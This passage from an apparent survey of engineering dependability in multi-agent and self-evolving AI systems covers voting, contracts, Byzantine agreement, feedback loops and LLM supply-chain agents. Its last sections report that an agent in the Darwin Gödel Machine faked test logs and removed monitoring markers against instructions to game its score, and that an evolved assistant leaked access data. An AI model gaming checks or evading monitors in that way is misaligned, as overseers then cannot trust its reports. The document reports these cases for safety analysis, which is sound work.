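Voting still helps in some settings. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports an experiment in which a vote among three versions of a program, all written by AI agents, cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. It also reports that Nogueira and colleagues got less than half of the improvement expected if versions failed independently, and that the choice of models mattered far more than the programming language or the prompts. So a company that wants to rely on voting has to measure how its particular models fail together on its particular task. The paper adds that no mix of models removes a fault in the specification, because every version shares it.

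### Contracts between members

When members depend on one another's behaviour, failure rates are not enough, so engineers write assume-guarantee contracts. Each contract pairs an assumption about a member's surroundings with a guarantee about the member's behaviour, and the guarantee applies only while the assumption holds.

For example, a packing robot might guarantee to release crates at least five seconds apart, assuming that the crates it receives weigh at most 20 kg. The conveyor behind it might guarantee not to jam, assuming that crates arrive at least four seconds apart and weigh at most 25 kg. If the warehouse accepts no crate over 20 kg, these contracts fit. In general, two contracts fit when each member's guarantee, together with what is known about the outside world, implies the other member's assumption. If the robot's owner later speeds it up to one crate every three seconds,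 the robot is arguably better at its job, but the contracts no longer fit and the conveyor is no longer guaranteed not to jam.

Contracts make it possible to replace a member without re-examining the whole group, as long as the new member assumes no more than the old one and guarantees no less. Maier wanted interfaces to do this, but a message format alone guarantees nothing about behaviour.

Groups of language-model agents tend to work from instructions in ordinary prose, which can easily leave out assumptions. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a supervising agent that told another agent to log in to a phone app with an email address as the username. The second agent had found in the documentation that the app required a phone number, but it didn't tell the supervisor, and the login failed. Each agent acted reasonably from its own point of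 view, but no contract between them specified the format of the username.

Guarantees that depend on each other in a circle are a subtler danger. Suppose two robots meet at a crossing, and each guarantees to cross eventually, assuming that the other does too. If both wait forever, neither has broken its contract, because neither's assumption came true. Similarly, if each robot guarantees to stay below walking speed whenever the other is below walking speed, both can speed through the warehouse without breaking their contracts.

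A circle is harmless if each guarantee reaches slightly further in time than the assumption behind it. Suppose both robots start below walking speed, and each guarantees to stay below it for the next tenth of a second if the other has stayed below it up to now. Neither robot can be the first to reach walking speed, so neither ever does. This argument works for promises that something bad will not happen, but not for promises that something good will eventually happen, because those can always be kept later. The robots at the crossing need something from outside the circle, such as a rule that the robot on the right goes first. Software agents can end up in the same position. For example, a coding agent may skip its tests because it expects a reviewer to catch any errors, while the reviewer approves quickly because the coding agent is supposed to have run the tests.

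### Agreement when some members can do anything

So far a failed member has given a wrong answer or none. Some faults are worse because the member sends contradictory messages to different neighbours. Computer scientists call such arbitrary faults Byzantine. Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved in 1980 that if up to f members may be faulty in this way, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to guarantee that the sound ones agree. A group therefore needs four members to tolerate one such fault and ten to tolerate three.

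Three members cannot reliably agree if one of them is faulty. Suppose A sends an instruction to B and C, which then compare what they received. B received "go", but C reports that A told it to stop. B cannot tell whether A sent contradictory messages or C is misreporting. Because C might be the faulty one, B has to follow A and go. But if A is the faulty one, C is in the same position with the instructions reversed, so it follows A and stops, and two sound members have reached different decisions. Adding a fourth member, D, solves the problem. B, C and D tell each other what A sent, and each follows the majority of the three reports. If one of them misreports, the other two still have two true reports out of three. If A is faulty, all three have the same reports and reach the same decision.

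The vote of three machines needed fewer members because every machine sent one answer to a single trusted voter. With such a voter, 2f + 1 members are enough. Unforgeable signatures also reduce the number needed, provided that messages arrive within a known time, because they prevent C from misreporting what A sent.

The theorem guarantees that sound members will agree and that they will follow a sound sender, but not that the sender's instruction is good. It also assumes that the number of faults stays within a fixed limit f, without estimating how likely that is. A group of a hundred copies of one model can tolerate 33 arbitrary faults, but a single input that misleads the model in the same way every time could cause a hundred.

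### Guarding the AI parts

These rules all need a failure rate or a guarantee for each member. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that engineers cannot establish a low enough failure rate or a strong enough guarantee for AI components. Testing alone is not enough. If all we know about a system is how long it has run without failure, the chance that it will run for as long again without failure is only about even. Airliners must suffer no more than about one catastrophic failure in a billion flying hours, and a billion hours is around 115,000 years. For conventional software, engineers make up the difference by examining the design until they have good reason to think it contains few faults or none. If that makes them 95% confident that there are no faults, each hour of testing without failure supports a prediction for about ten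 further hours. They cannot examine a neural network in this way because nobody understands its inner workings in enough detail.

Bloomfield and Rushby therefore put as little trust as possible in the AI parts. Simpler components, built and checked by conventional methods, monitor the AI while it runs and override it when necessary. Their example is an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a set block of airspace. AI may fly the aircraft, but a conventional navigation system checks its position, and a conventional guidance system takes over if it is about to leave that airspace. The safety argument then depends on these two systems, so it holds even if the AI flies badly.

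A guard this simple has a mathematical advantage as well. Multiplying the failure rates of two systems is risky because both may find the same situations difficult. But a very simple guard may contain no faults at all, and whether it does is a fixed fact about its design that does not vary with the difficulty of the situation. Littlewood and Rushby showed in earlier work that one may multiply the AI's failure rate by the chance that the guard is imperfect. If the AI fails once in 10,000 demands and there is a 1% chance that the guard contains any fault, the two together fail at most about once in a million. (Engineers still have to justify the 1%, and to be sure that the guard's specification covers every hazard.)

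The approach works less well when the guard has to perceive the world. A conventional program can check whether a car's planned manoeuvre would hit a pedestrian, but first it needs the pedestrian's location, which self-driving cars mostly find using machine learning. If the guard relies on the perception of the AI it is guarding, it will miss any pedestrian the AI misses. Perception can also fail after a pedestrian has been detected. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car detected her, but in the 5.6 seconds before the impact it classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and it never correctly predicted her path.

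Engineers can give the guard a cruder way of sensing its surroundings that needs no AI, such as a radar that triggers emergency braking. This covers collisions straight ahead, but an American study sorted accidents into 37 categories, and a car that keeps braking abruptly is unpleasant and possibly dangerous. Engineers can also give the guard its own, separately developed AI perception. Bloomfield and Rushby call it simplistic to argue that two systems that each fail once in 10,000 times will fail together once in 100 million times. Nobody can feasibly test for independence at that level, and some scenes are hard for any system to interpret.

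They recommend using diverse AI for a more modest purpose. Nuclear power stations have a control system for normal running, a limitation system that intervenes when the plant drifts towards its limits, and a shutdown system that engineers have checked to a very high standard. The limitation system makes shutdowns rarer, but the claim of safety depends on the shutdown system. Similarly, a second AI in a car could reduce how often the crude emergency brake has to act. This is a sensible arrangement, although it leaves open whether the brake covers enough of the hazards.

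Language-model agents have a similar problem. A few lines of ordinary code can block any payment above a limit, which is about as close as an office task gets to the aircraft's boundary. But checking whether an invoice is genuine requires reading and judgement, so the guard would probably be another language model, which may make some of the same errors as the agent.

### What happens in groups of language-model agents

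Cemri and colleagues collected 1,642 records of groups of agents at work, built with seven software frameworks. The groups failed at between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks, depending on the framework. Human experts sorted the failures into fourteen kinds and agreed closely with each other (a kappa of 0.88, where 1 would be perfect). These kinds fall into three families: failures that come from the design of the group, such as an agent disregarding its assigned task; failures that arise between agents, as with the username; and failures to check the result. The percentages are out of date because the models were of the GPT-4o generation. They also don't show that working in groups caused the failures, because a single agent might have failed at the same tasks.

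A comparison with single agents is therefore more informative. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of model, task and group design, with the same tools, prompts and total computing budget for groups and single agents. In the independent design, agents worked separately and a final step combined their outputs. In the centralised design, a lead agent assigned the work and checked it. In the decentralised design, agents debated with one another. The hybrid design had a lead agent but also allowed some direct exchanges between agents. The most capable models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table gives the change in success relative to a single agent.

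| Task | Worst group design | Best group design |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Research on the web | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks with many tools | −11% | +6% |
| Fixing bugs in software | −15% | −2% |
| Command-line work | −19% | +2% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

The overall average was −0.3%, which describes none of these tasks well. Financial analysis divides naturally because one agent can read the news while another reads company filings, but crafting does not. A single agent made a stone wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting the wall. A centralised group assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to separate agents, although only the crafting job was necessary, and used much of its budget on messages. Centralised groups took an average of 27.7 turns per task, compared with 7.2 for single agents.

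Kim, Gu and colleagues report that independent groups amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised groups 4.4 times. These figures measure the extra work that coordination failures cause, as estimated from the agents' written records. The effect on completed tasks was much smaller. On average, independent groups failed at 63% of tasks and single agents at 53%, a ratio of about 1.2, while centralised groups failed about as often as single agents. In the study's statistical model, error amplification had no significant effect of its own on success. The independent groups also did not vote. The final step only joined their outputs together, so their poor results are not evidence against the redundancy rule.

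Groups seemed to stop helping once a single agent succeeded at more than about 45% of a task's instances. This threshold correctly separated 94% of the cases on two benchmarks that used eight models each, but the corresponding term in the statistical model became uncertain once the analysis accounted for having only six benchmarks. Mixing models did not help on web research, where centralised groups of mixed models scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than groups made up only of the stronger model. If the threshold holds up, groups built mainly to improve success rates should become less useful as single models improve, while groups that exist because their members have different owners will remain.

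*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) extends Cemri and colleagues' list of failures to agents that serve different people and keep information private, which makes them much more like a system of systems. Some failures carry over unchanged, such as delegating a job and then ignoring the result. Others have no counterpart in the older list, such as failing because nobody discovers that a member of the group has the ability the task needs. An act can also serve one owner loyally and be a failure from another's point of view, so there may be no single answer to whether the group worked.

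*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes groups of agents that estimated probabilities. In one group, agents arranged in a chain passed on weak evidence, and the last agent stated a confident figure without checking it. In another, agents criticised each other's estimates until a correct minority abandoned its own. The second case is a problem for designs that rely on redundancy, because the agents started with different views and discussion removed the difference. These are single cases and give little evidence of how often such failures occur, but both are of kinds that Cemri and colleagues had already listed.

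### An attempt at general rules

Each of these rules covers one kind of connection. Some mathematicians hope to find a more general account in category theory, which studies how structures combine. Hernández and Sánchez-Soto (2026), in *A Categorial and Sheaf-Theoretic Semantics for Autonomic Component Ensembles*, start from a programming language in which a group consists of whichever robots currently meet some condition, such as having a low battery. They describe the robots' information with a sheaf, a mathematical object that records which pieces of local information fit together consistently. If robots A and B have a map of one area, and B and C have a map of the next, the two maps can be glued together as long as they match on B's observations. A failure of the group then appears as local information that cannot be glued.

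The idea is attractive because engineers can check consistency between neighbours locally. The one worked example is less convincing. A and B put the edge of some terrain at a height of 10, as do B and C, but A and C put it at 15. The height A and C agree on contradicts the height each agreed with B, and comparing two of A's own records would reveal this without advanced mathematics. Hernández and Sánchez-Soto nevertheless present it as a deep obstruction, of the kind that arises when all neighbours agree and the whole still does not fit. The paper also gives no way to derive the group's failure rate from its members' failure rates. Its most useful point for self-changing systems is that when robots change their rules of interaction, the mathematical object changes too, so earlier proofs go out of date just as earlier simulations do.

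### The assumptions these rules share

The rules all rest on four assumptions. The first is that the members are known and fixed. The chain has twenty steps, the vote has three voters, and 3f + 1 is meaningless unless somebody can count the members and tell them apart. Contracts allow members to be replaced, but only if someone checks a new member's contract before that member starts work.

They also assume stable behaviour. A failure rate of 1% measured in past tests is useful for prediction only if the member and the situations it meets stay sufficiently like those in the tests. Behaviour can be stable without being simple or predictable. For example, a language model that gives different answers to the same question can still have a steady error rate. Contracts also need stability, because a guarantee that engineers verified for one version of a member may not hold for the next.

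Members' influence on one another must also be bounded. The calculation for a chain assumes that a step can receive a bad input but cannot change how the next step works. Contracts set the bound explicitly by stating what each member may expect from its neighbours, and guards set it by overriding actions outside a permitted range. The forecasting agents that persuaded a correct minority to abandon its view had no such bound. Feedback between members that keep reacting to one another is even harder to bound.

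Finally, the members must not all fail together. This matters most obviously for redundancy, but it also matters for guards, because a guard that shares the AI's blind spot will approve the AI's mistakes. Engineers can tolerate some shared failure if they know how much there is, as in the vote where one failure in ten affected all three machines. But the amount depends on the whole group, so replacing a single member can change it, and copying a member can add votes without adding any independence.

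## Self-adaptation: members that react to one another

Adaptation challenges the assumption of bounded influence more than it challenges the other three. An adaptive member stays within the limits its designers set, but it responds to its surroundings, and in a group those surroundings include other members that are responding to it.

Engineers accept this risk because a group that cannot adapt fails when conditions change. Horváth and Tavčar give four reasons for making systems adaptive. Designers cannot foresee everything people will want from a system or every way it will have to operate. They cannot protect it from every change in its environment, and new technology may later let it perform better than they programmed it to. The case is stronger for systems of systems. Cavalcante and colleagues point out that the designers of the councils' flood-monitoring arrangement do not fully know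 the flood zone or the available drones in advance. If one council recalls its drones and the others keep to their original sectors, part of the flood goes unwatched even though every remaining drone works perfectly.

### The adaptation loop

*Decentralized Self-Adaptive Systems* (Quin, Weyns and Gheibi, 2021) divides an adaptive system into a managed system, which does the work, and a managing system, which changes it. One of the paper's examples is a network of sensors that guards a building. The network has to report suspicious events quickly and reliably while using little energy, and interference can block its radio links.

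The managing system starts by monitoring, recording, say, how many messages arrive and how much charge each battery has left. It then analyses these readings against its goals. If 90% of messages arrive and the goal is 98%, it looks for settings that would do better. Next it plans a change, such as sending one sensor's messages through a neighbour, and executes the plan by altering the routes. All four steps use shared knowledge, which here might include a map of the links, the goals and a record of earlier changes.

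Here the verification step that Horváth and Tavčar would add might calculate whether the neighbour's battery can support the extra traffic. Their validation step would measure whether 98% of messages now arrive. If the system's model of the building is wrong, a bad plan can pass verification, and only validation will reveal the problem.

Neither check deals well with a second system that is adapting at the same time. Suppose the building's wifi also looks for the clearest radio channel. The sensors and the wifi are both on channel 1, detect interference, and find channel 6 empty. Each plan passes verification because channel 6 is empty when each system checks it. Both then move there, fail validation, and move back. They could repeat this indefinitely, although either would have settled at once if the other had stayed on channel 1.

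### Two booksellers on Amazon

In the spring of 2011, a biologist tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology, on Amazon. Used copies started at $35.54, but the two sellers offering new copies listed them at $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95. Michael Eisen reloaded the page over the following days and explains the prices in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. Once a day, one seller, profnath, set its price at 0.9983 times that of the other, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one.

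Both rules make commercial sense. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted the lowest price by a small margin. Eisen guessed that bordeebook had no copy and would have to buy profnath's to fill an order, so its price had to be well above profnath's. Some buyers might pay the extra for bordeebook's reputation, since it had far more customer ratings. Either program would have set one sensible price and stopped if its rival's price had never moved.

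Together, the two rules multiplied the price in every round by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684

which is a rise of nearly 27%. The recorded prices fit this closely. The higher opening price, which Nanopolitan's *Internet Meme of the Day* (2011) gives, is 1.270589 times the lower one. Two rounds from there lead to $3,536,675.16, and Eisen saw $3,536,675.57 at the end of the second day. Ten rounds lead to about $23.7 million, and the price peaked on 18 April at $23,698,655.93.

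The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, apparently because somebody had noticed the price, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. If the climb had also started from around $106, it would have taken about forty rounds, or nearly six weeks, to reach the prices the biologist first saw.

Both programs applied their owners' rules correctly, and a test of either one alone would have found nothing wrong, except perhaps that it had no upper limit on price.

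### The small-gain rule

The booksellers' prices ran away because nothing in either rule tied them to what the book was worth. Suppose two more careful sellers, A and B, also take their own costs into account:

A's price = 20 + 0.5 × B's price

B's price = 20 + 0.8 × A's price

These rules are satisfied when A charges $50 and B charges $60. Now suppose someone at B mistypes the price as $70. A responds with $55, and B responds to that with $64. The deviation in B's price has shrunk from $10 to $4, because 10 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 4. After another round it is $1.60. In general, if the two members' reactions are g₁ and g₂, a deviation d₀ becomes after n rounds

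dₙ = (g₁ × g₂)ⁿ × d₀

The deviation dies out if the product of the reactions, ignoring any minus sign, is below one, and grows if it is above one. Engineers call the strength of a reaction its gain. George Zames proved a general version of this rule, the small-gain theorem, in 1966. He showed that two systems that are each stable alone remain stable in a loop if the product of their gains is below one, where a system's gain is the greatest factor by which it can magnify a disturbance. The theorem also covers systems with memory and with irregular responses.

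A member may therefore magnify disturbances, as long as the others damp them enough. For example, a member with a gain of 1.25 is harmless in a loop whose total gain is 0.5. Damping by one member doesn't guarantee that the loop is stable. Profnath reduced every price it reacted to, but only by 0.17%, and the loop still ran away.

The rule also does not guarantee that the members will settle anywhere useful. If bordeebook had used a multiplier of 1.001, the product of the two multipliers would have been about 0.9993, and both prices would have fallen slowly towards zero.

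To apply the rule, engineers need an upper bound on how strongly each member reacts in any situation it may meet, and they need to know all the paths by which members affect one another, including indirect ones such as a shared radio band. In a system of systems, each owner may know the gain of only its own member. The rule also uses worst-case gains, which may never occur together, so it will rule out some loops that would have been fine.

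### Members that learn

A member that learns may change its gain after engineers have measured it in testing. For example, two pricing programs might each learn to respond slightly more strongly to the other's prices because doing so has improved its results so far. The product of their gains gradually rises from 0.98 to 1.02. Both programs are still within their permitted ranges, and each may be performing better by its owner's measure. But a disturbance that would have halved in about 34 rounds at 0.98 now doubles in about 35.

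As this drift raises the product, the system recovers more slowly from disturbances. A disturbance halves in one round when the product is 0.5, but takes about 34 rounds to halve when the product is 0.98. Operators can watch for this slowdown without knowing how any member works inside, although the warning is useful only if the members learn slowly enough for someone to act on it.

*Towards a Research Agenda for Understanding and Managing Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Systems*, by Weyns, Calinescu and colleagues, reports on a 2023 meeting of thirty researchers, who concluded that machine learning both reduces uncertainty in adaptive systems and adds to it. One of their examples is a robot that helps a person with early Alzheimer's disease to cook pasta. A classifier judges from video whether the person is tired, and if so, the robot speaks more slowly. But slow speech might bore the person,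 and if the classifier mistook boredom for tiredness, the robot would slow down further. The person's reactions would then be part of a feedback loop whose gain nobody has measured.

Weyns and colleagues propose a design process that checks for such interactions between loops at the end of each pass, and repeats until a pass finds no new uncertainty. This is sensible, but the design team may stop too early if there are interactions it hasn't thought to look for.

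### Language-model agents in a supply chain

The Beer Game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s, shows how delay can make members that react to one another overreact. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each order beer every week from the next firm up the chain. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, the players may not talk, and a shipment typically takes two weeks to arrive. Players who run short tend to order too much because they forget the beer already on its way. Small changes in demand therefore become large swings in orders at the factory, which economists call the bullwhip effect.

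In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026), Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues gave all four roles to language models and compared the results with those of more than 100 students. In the best set-up, the agents' costs were up to 80% lower than the students'. However, costs differed greatly between games. Across 30 games with the same demand, agents based on GPT-5 mini had an average cost of 3,927, but a cost of 8,644 in the worst game. Agents based on Qwen-3 4B, the best model in that comparison, had an average cost of 1,585 and a cost of 2,847 in the worst game.

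Those differences also grew along the chain. The Qwen retailer's orders in a given week hardly varied from game to game, but the distributor's and the factory's varied a great deal, and the variation increased over the weeks. Long and colleagues call this "agent bullwhip". Customers behaved identically in every game, so the differences must have started with the agents. Amplification multiplies along a chain as it does round a loop. If each firm doubled the variance it received, the factory's orders would have eight times the variance of the retailer's.

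Voting did not reduce the differences between games, even when Long and colleagues had each agent generate 100 answers instead of 10 and place the most common order. They attribute this to systematic mistakes, such as ignoring beer in transit, which more samples from the same model only repeat. That can't be the whole explanation, because a mistake that never varied would affect every game in the same way. Voting probably left some small differences between games, which the chain then magnified.

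In 2026, *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* reported the same amplification of orders in teams of identical agents, even when demand was simple and known to everyone. The agents' orders varied much less than those of human players in earlier studies. Steadier ordering evidently does not remove the bullwhip effect if each agent still overreacts to the next. Both results come from simulations of a single supply chain, and newer models may well play better, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size.

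### Slowing, capping and coordinating

One remedy is for fewer members to react at once. Suppose a warehouse aisle has ten robots too many, and every robot acts on the same congestion report. Thirty leave, so the aisle is twenty short, and sixty enter after the next report. If each robot that wants to move has only a three-in-ten chance of doing so, about nine leave after the first report, and the aisle has only about one robot too many.

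This works because the robots were overcorrecting. The booksellers were reinforcing each other's price increases, so gentler reactions would only have delayed the result. If bordeebook had moved three tenths of the way to its target price each day, the price would still have risen by about 8% a round.

Engineers can also run loops at different speeds. Quin and colleagues describe an online service in which fast loops decide how many copies of each component to run, and a slower loop above them sets the overall policy. The slower loop can then wait for the fast loops to settle before it responds. But the system responds late when the policy itself needs to change quickly. Different speeds are also harder to arrange when no member has authority over the others, since a seller who agrees to reprice once a week may lose customers to one who reprices every hour.

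A cap limits the damage even when nobody knows the gains, but it has to apply to the right quantity. A 5% limit on each day's price change would only have slowed the rise in the booksellers' prices, while a ceiling of a few hundred dollars would have stopped it. Long and colleagues tried a fixed budget that an agent's orders could not exceed. They also tried a central agent that told everyone the current customer demand but made no decisions. The table shows the change in the chain's total cost.

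| Model | Budget cap | Sharing current demand |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −39% | −38% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −41% | −25% |
| GPT-5 mini | −25% | −18% |
| Qwen-3 4B | −3% | −7% |

The cap helped least where the agents were already playing well. It blocks a large order even when demand really has jumped.

Sharing more information can also make results worse. When the central agent added five weeks of demand history and an analysis of it, the weaker models improved, but the more advanced ones did worse than when it shared only current demand. What members share may matter more than how much they share. In a Beer Game experiment in *Ripple Effect Protocol* (2025), agents that exchanged orders and free-text reasons had costs of $7,300. When they also exchanged structured information about how flexible their decisions were, costs fell to $4,251, and the chain recovered from shocks in three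 or four rounds instead of ten or more. This information about flexibility is close to what engineers need to know to apply the small-gain rule.

Long and colleagues found that retraining the agents on the costs of the whole chain improved reliability most, because it changed how the agents reacted to one another. This requires someone who can see those costs and retrain the agents. One company can do that with its own agents, but four independent firms would have to agree to it.

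For systems of systems, Quin and colleagues cite three designs that trade independence against assurance. If every member adapts alone, its designers keep full freedom but can guarantee little about the whole. If members plan their changes together, designers can support stronger guarantees, but each system depends on the others. In the third design, which falls between these two, members share observations but decide separately. This would have given the sensors and the wifi the same information about interference, but would not have stopped them from both choosing channel 6.

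### Members that assess their own fit

Many arrangements have no centre with enough knowledge or authority to coordinate them. The self-improving system integration programme, a series of research workshops that began in 2014, aims to have the members coordinate themselves. Bellman, Botev and colleagues (2018) review the programme's first five years in *Self-improving System Integration*. They consider integration successful when a member still does its most important work well enough, comes to no harm and gains something from taking part.

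In one design, each member has an observer and a controller. The observer looks for signs that other members are affecting this one, for patterns that no single member produces, and for gaps in the member's knowledge. The controller can test a change in a sandbox, a simulation separate from the real system, before making it. A supervisor above them can change the member's goals.

An observer of this kind might well have caught the booksellers' loop, since Eisen recovered both multipliers by watching two public prices. Most influences are less visible, so a member may have to change its own behaviour slightly and see how its neighbours respond. Bellman and colleagues want such experiments run in partly controlled conditions because they may disturb the systems under test. If two neighbours experiment at once, each may mistake the other's experiment for a response to its own. Self-assessment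 therefore adds another loop that must satisfy the small-gain rule.

Parts of the programme have worked. Bellman and colleagues cite experiments with low-power sensor networks whose members kept track of which others were trustworthy and could trust a member again after it had failed. This made the networks more reliable and reduced overhead. But Bellman and colleagues list the central measurement, how well a member is integrated, as an open problem, because knowledge from before the system started running may be absent or out of date.

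### Gaps in the research

Quin and colleagues surveyed 96 studies of decentralised adaptation, in which several components share at least one step of the adaptation loop. The studies contain many working designs, most commonly hierarchies of loops. Researchers usually chose decentralisation because the problem was already spread out (41 studies) or the system had to grow large (38). In only 14 studies did they give reliability as a reason, often because they wanted to avoid depending on a single component.

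Only 14 studies discussed the drawbacks of decentralisation, which were mostly losses of efficiency, simplicity of design or security. Some results also depend on generous assumptions. One design was based on the assumption that communication works perfectly and components never fail, which removes much of the difficulty of making a system dependable.

Researchers called for guarantees that the system will meet its goals in eleven studies, for ways to handle conflicting decisions in eight, and for research into emergent behaviour in only two, although both the booksellers' spiral and the agents' bullwhip were emergent. The survey covers work up to early 2021, but participants in the 2023 seminar found a similar gap. Weyns and colleagues report that engineers have notations for different kinds of uncertainty but none for how those kinds interact. For now, a team that wants to apply the small-gain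 rule to a mixed group has to trace the paths of influence and measure the reactions itself, then measure them again whenever a member retrains.

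## Self-evolution: successors that outdate the evidence

A member that retrains may react more strongly than before, but it usually still does the job that engineers tested. A self-evolving member can gain a new function or hand its job to a successor, and then the assumption of stable behaviour is in trouble. A short argument states the problem:

1. Evidence that a system is dependable concerns the version that engineers examined.
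2. A self-evolving system replaces that version.
3. So the evidence lapses, unless someone shows that the property it supported survives the change.

The first premise is true of tests, because a thousand correct deliveries by one version of a robot's software are evidence about that version only. But some evidence concerns only part of a system. The safety argument for Bloomfield and Rushby's unmanned aircraft depends on its conventional navigation and guidance systems, so the argument would still hold if the AI pilot rewrote itself completely, provided the pilot could not alter those systems.

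The second premise is true by definition, though the replacement is rarely total. Many self-evolving agents rewrite the instructions, notes and tools around a language model whose weights stay fixed. Evidence that the model reads French will probably still apply to the successor, but evidence that the agent refuses dangerous requests may not, because refusal also depends on the instructions.

"Lapses" is also too strong a word for the effect of a single small change on the evidence, but small risks accumulate over many changes, as they do along a chain of steps. If each change has an independent 1% chance of introducing a dangerous fault, the chance that fifty successive changes introduce none is about 61%. The bigger difficulty is estimating the 1%, because it depends on the process that produces the changes, and testing the original version cannot reveal it.

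### An architecture for self-evolution

*The Vision of Self-Evolving Computing Systems* (Weyns, Bäck and colleagues, 2022) proposed a design that would make evolution orderly. One of its examples is a city traffic system whose camera lenses have become dirty. The system keeps a model of its own parts, goals and surroundings. A detector flags the poor images as a condition that the system was not built for, and starts an evolution engine. The engine searches a "computing warehouse", a catalogue of human-written components with machine-readable data sheets, and finds a module that removes noise from images. It then tests variants of the system in a sandbox until one meets the goals, and installs that variant in the real system.

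The engine needs a defined target. In *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain*, Weyns and Andersson (2023) specify it with an operational design domain (ODD), a concept from self-driving cars, where engineers state the conditions in which a car may operate, such as road types and speeds. They define the ODD as a set of pairs, each combining a level of usefulness with a context in which the system can provide it. For a network of battery-powered sensors, usefulness might be the number of messages delivered per second, and the context might be the amount of radio interference.

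Their example network delivers at most 30 messages a second, and only when interference is weak. Its owners want up to 40, even with moderate interference. The engine finds a radio module whose data sheet promises up to 50 and tests it in the sandbox. If the trials succeed, the network's domain grows:

ODD after evolution = original ODD ∪ target ODD

The union sign means that the network can still do everything it could do before. Yet the sandbox trials that Weyns and Andersson describe gather evidence mainly about the target. If the new module drained the batteries faster, the network could reach 40 messages a second but no longer last the five to eight years that the old design managed under light load. Adding a module does not guarantee that the equation holds, so engineers should treat it as a requirement to test across the old domain as well.

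By 2022, industry used self-adaptation widely, and software firms had automated much of the testing and installation of new versions. Anomaly detectors existed too, but they failed on complex data. The warehouses, the shared vocabulary for matching a need to a data sheet, and the evolution engine itself were still proposals. Weyns and Andersson call their architecture exploratory and in parts speculative. They list another open problem, that the managed system and the managing system have to evolve together.

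Language-model agents have since become a rough substitute for the engine and the catalogue, because they can read ordinary documentation and install code from public repositories. They lack the certification that Weyns, Bäck and colleagues thought a warehouse might require. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) hid malicious code in eight popular software projects to make 371 samples, and asked six models to turn the projects into tools. The most cautious model refused only 7% of the time. Its refusal rate rose to 69% when the instructions told it to assess the project's safety first, which still let nearly a third of the malicious projects through.

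### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Two decades ago Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with tests and presents a working system. The system starts with one coding agent made of a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), a command line and a crude tool for editing files. The agent studies logs of its own attempts at programming tasks, proposes a feature that might have helped, and writes that feature into its own code, creating a new agent. The system then gives the new agent ten programming tasks to check that it can still edit code. If it can't, the system discards it. Otherwise, the system tests it further and stores it in an archive with its score.

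The system then picks the next parent from the whole archive. An agent's chance of selection rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it already has, but never reaches zero. Weak agents can therefore still have descendants, which turned out to be useful because two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their parents.

After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of its tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20% for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The new features were similar to what a human programmer might have added, such as the ability to replace one passage of a file instead of overwriting all of it, or to make several attempts and choose the best. When the original agent had to make all the changes,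 progress soon levelled off, so the successors seem to have become better at improving themselves.

The gains extended beyond SWE-bench, the benchmark on which the agent had evolved. It also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about double the original agent's score. When both agents ran on a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved one solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks and the original solved 19%.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues did not let the system alter the model's weights or the process that selects parents and maintains the archive. Later systems have loosened such limits. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while it works. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, in which even the procedure for making modifications can be modified. That removes a fixed part that a safety argument might have relied on.

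A worrying side experiment outweighs the impressive benchmark results. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that the model sometimes wrote a fake record of a test run instead of running the tests, and later treated the record as proof that its code worked. Zhang, Hu and colleagues asked the system to fix this. Their scoring program relied on special markers that the agent's code attached to real tool use. If the markers appeared in the model's own prose, the model was imitating a tool instead of using one.

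One agent reached the perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage. It had removed the markers, against explicit instructions, so the scoring program could no longer detect the underlying problem, which remained. Another lineage made real repairs but reached only 1.67, so selection by score would have favored the agent that cheated. The researchers caught the cheating because the archive records every change to the code. They had hidden the scoring functions from the agents, and report that this kind of cheating was more frequent when they did not.

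This is relevant to the third step of the argument. When a change makes the evidence outdated, new tests can replace it only if the successor can't influence what those tests measure.

### Safety lost during evolution

The benchmarks for the Darwin Gödel Machine measured programming ability. An agent could do well on them and still become careless with private data or more willing to write malicious software, and several studies have looked for such declines in safety.

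In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) had agents act as personal assistant to a fictional user, with access to emails, calendars, and financial and health records. In each of 48 task sequences, an agent first handled ordinary requests and could use the feedback to rewrite its instructions, memory procedures or tools. The researchers then switched evolution off and tested the agent in situations where its new habits might be out of place. For example, after making a useful change to its instructions in an earlier task, one agent gave out access information that the recipient didn't need, while a copy that had not evolved withheld it.

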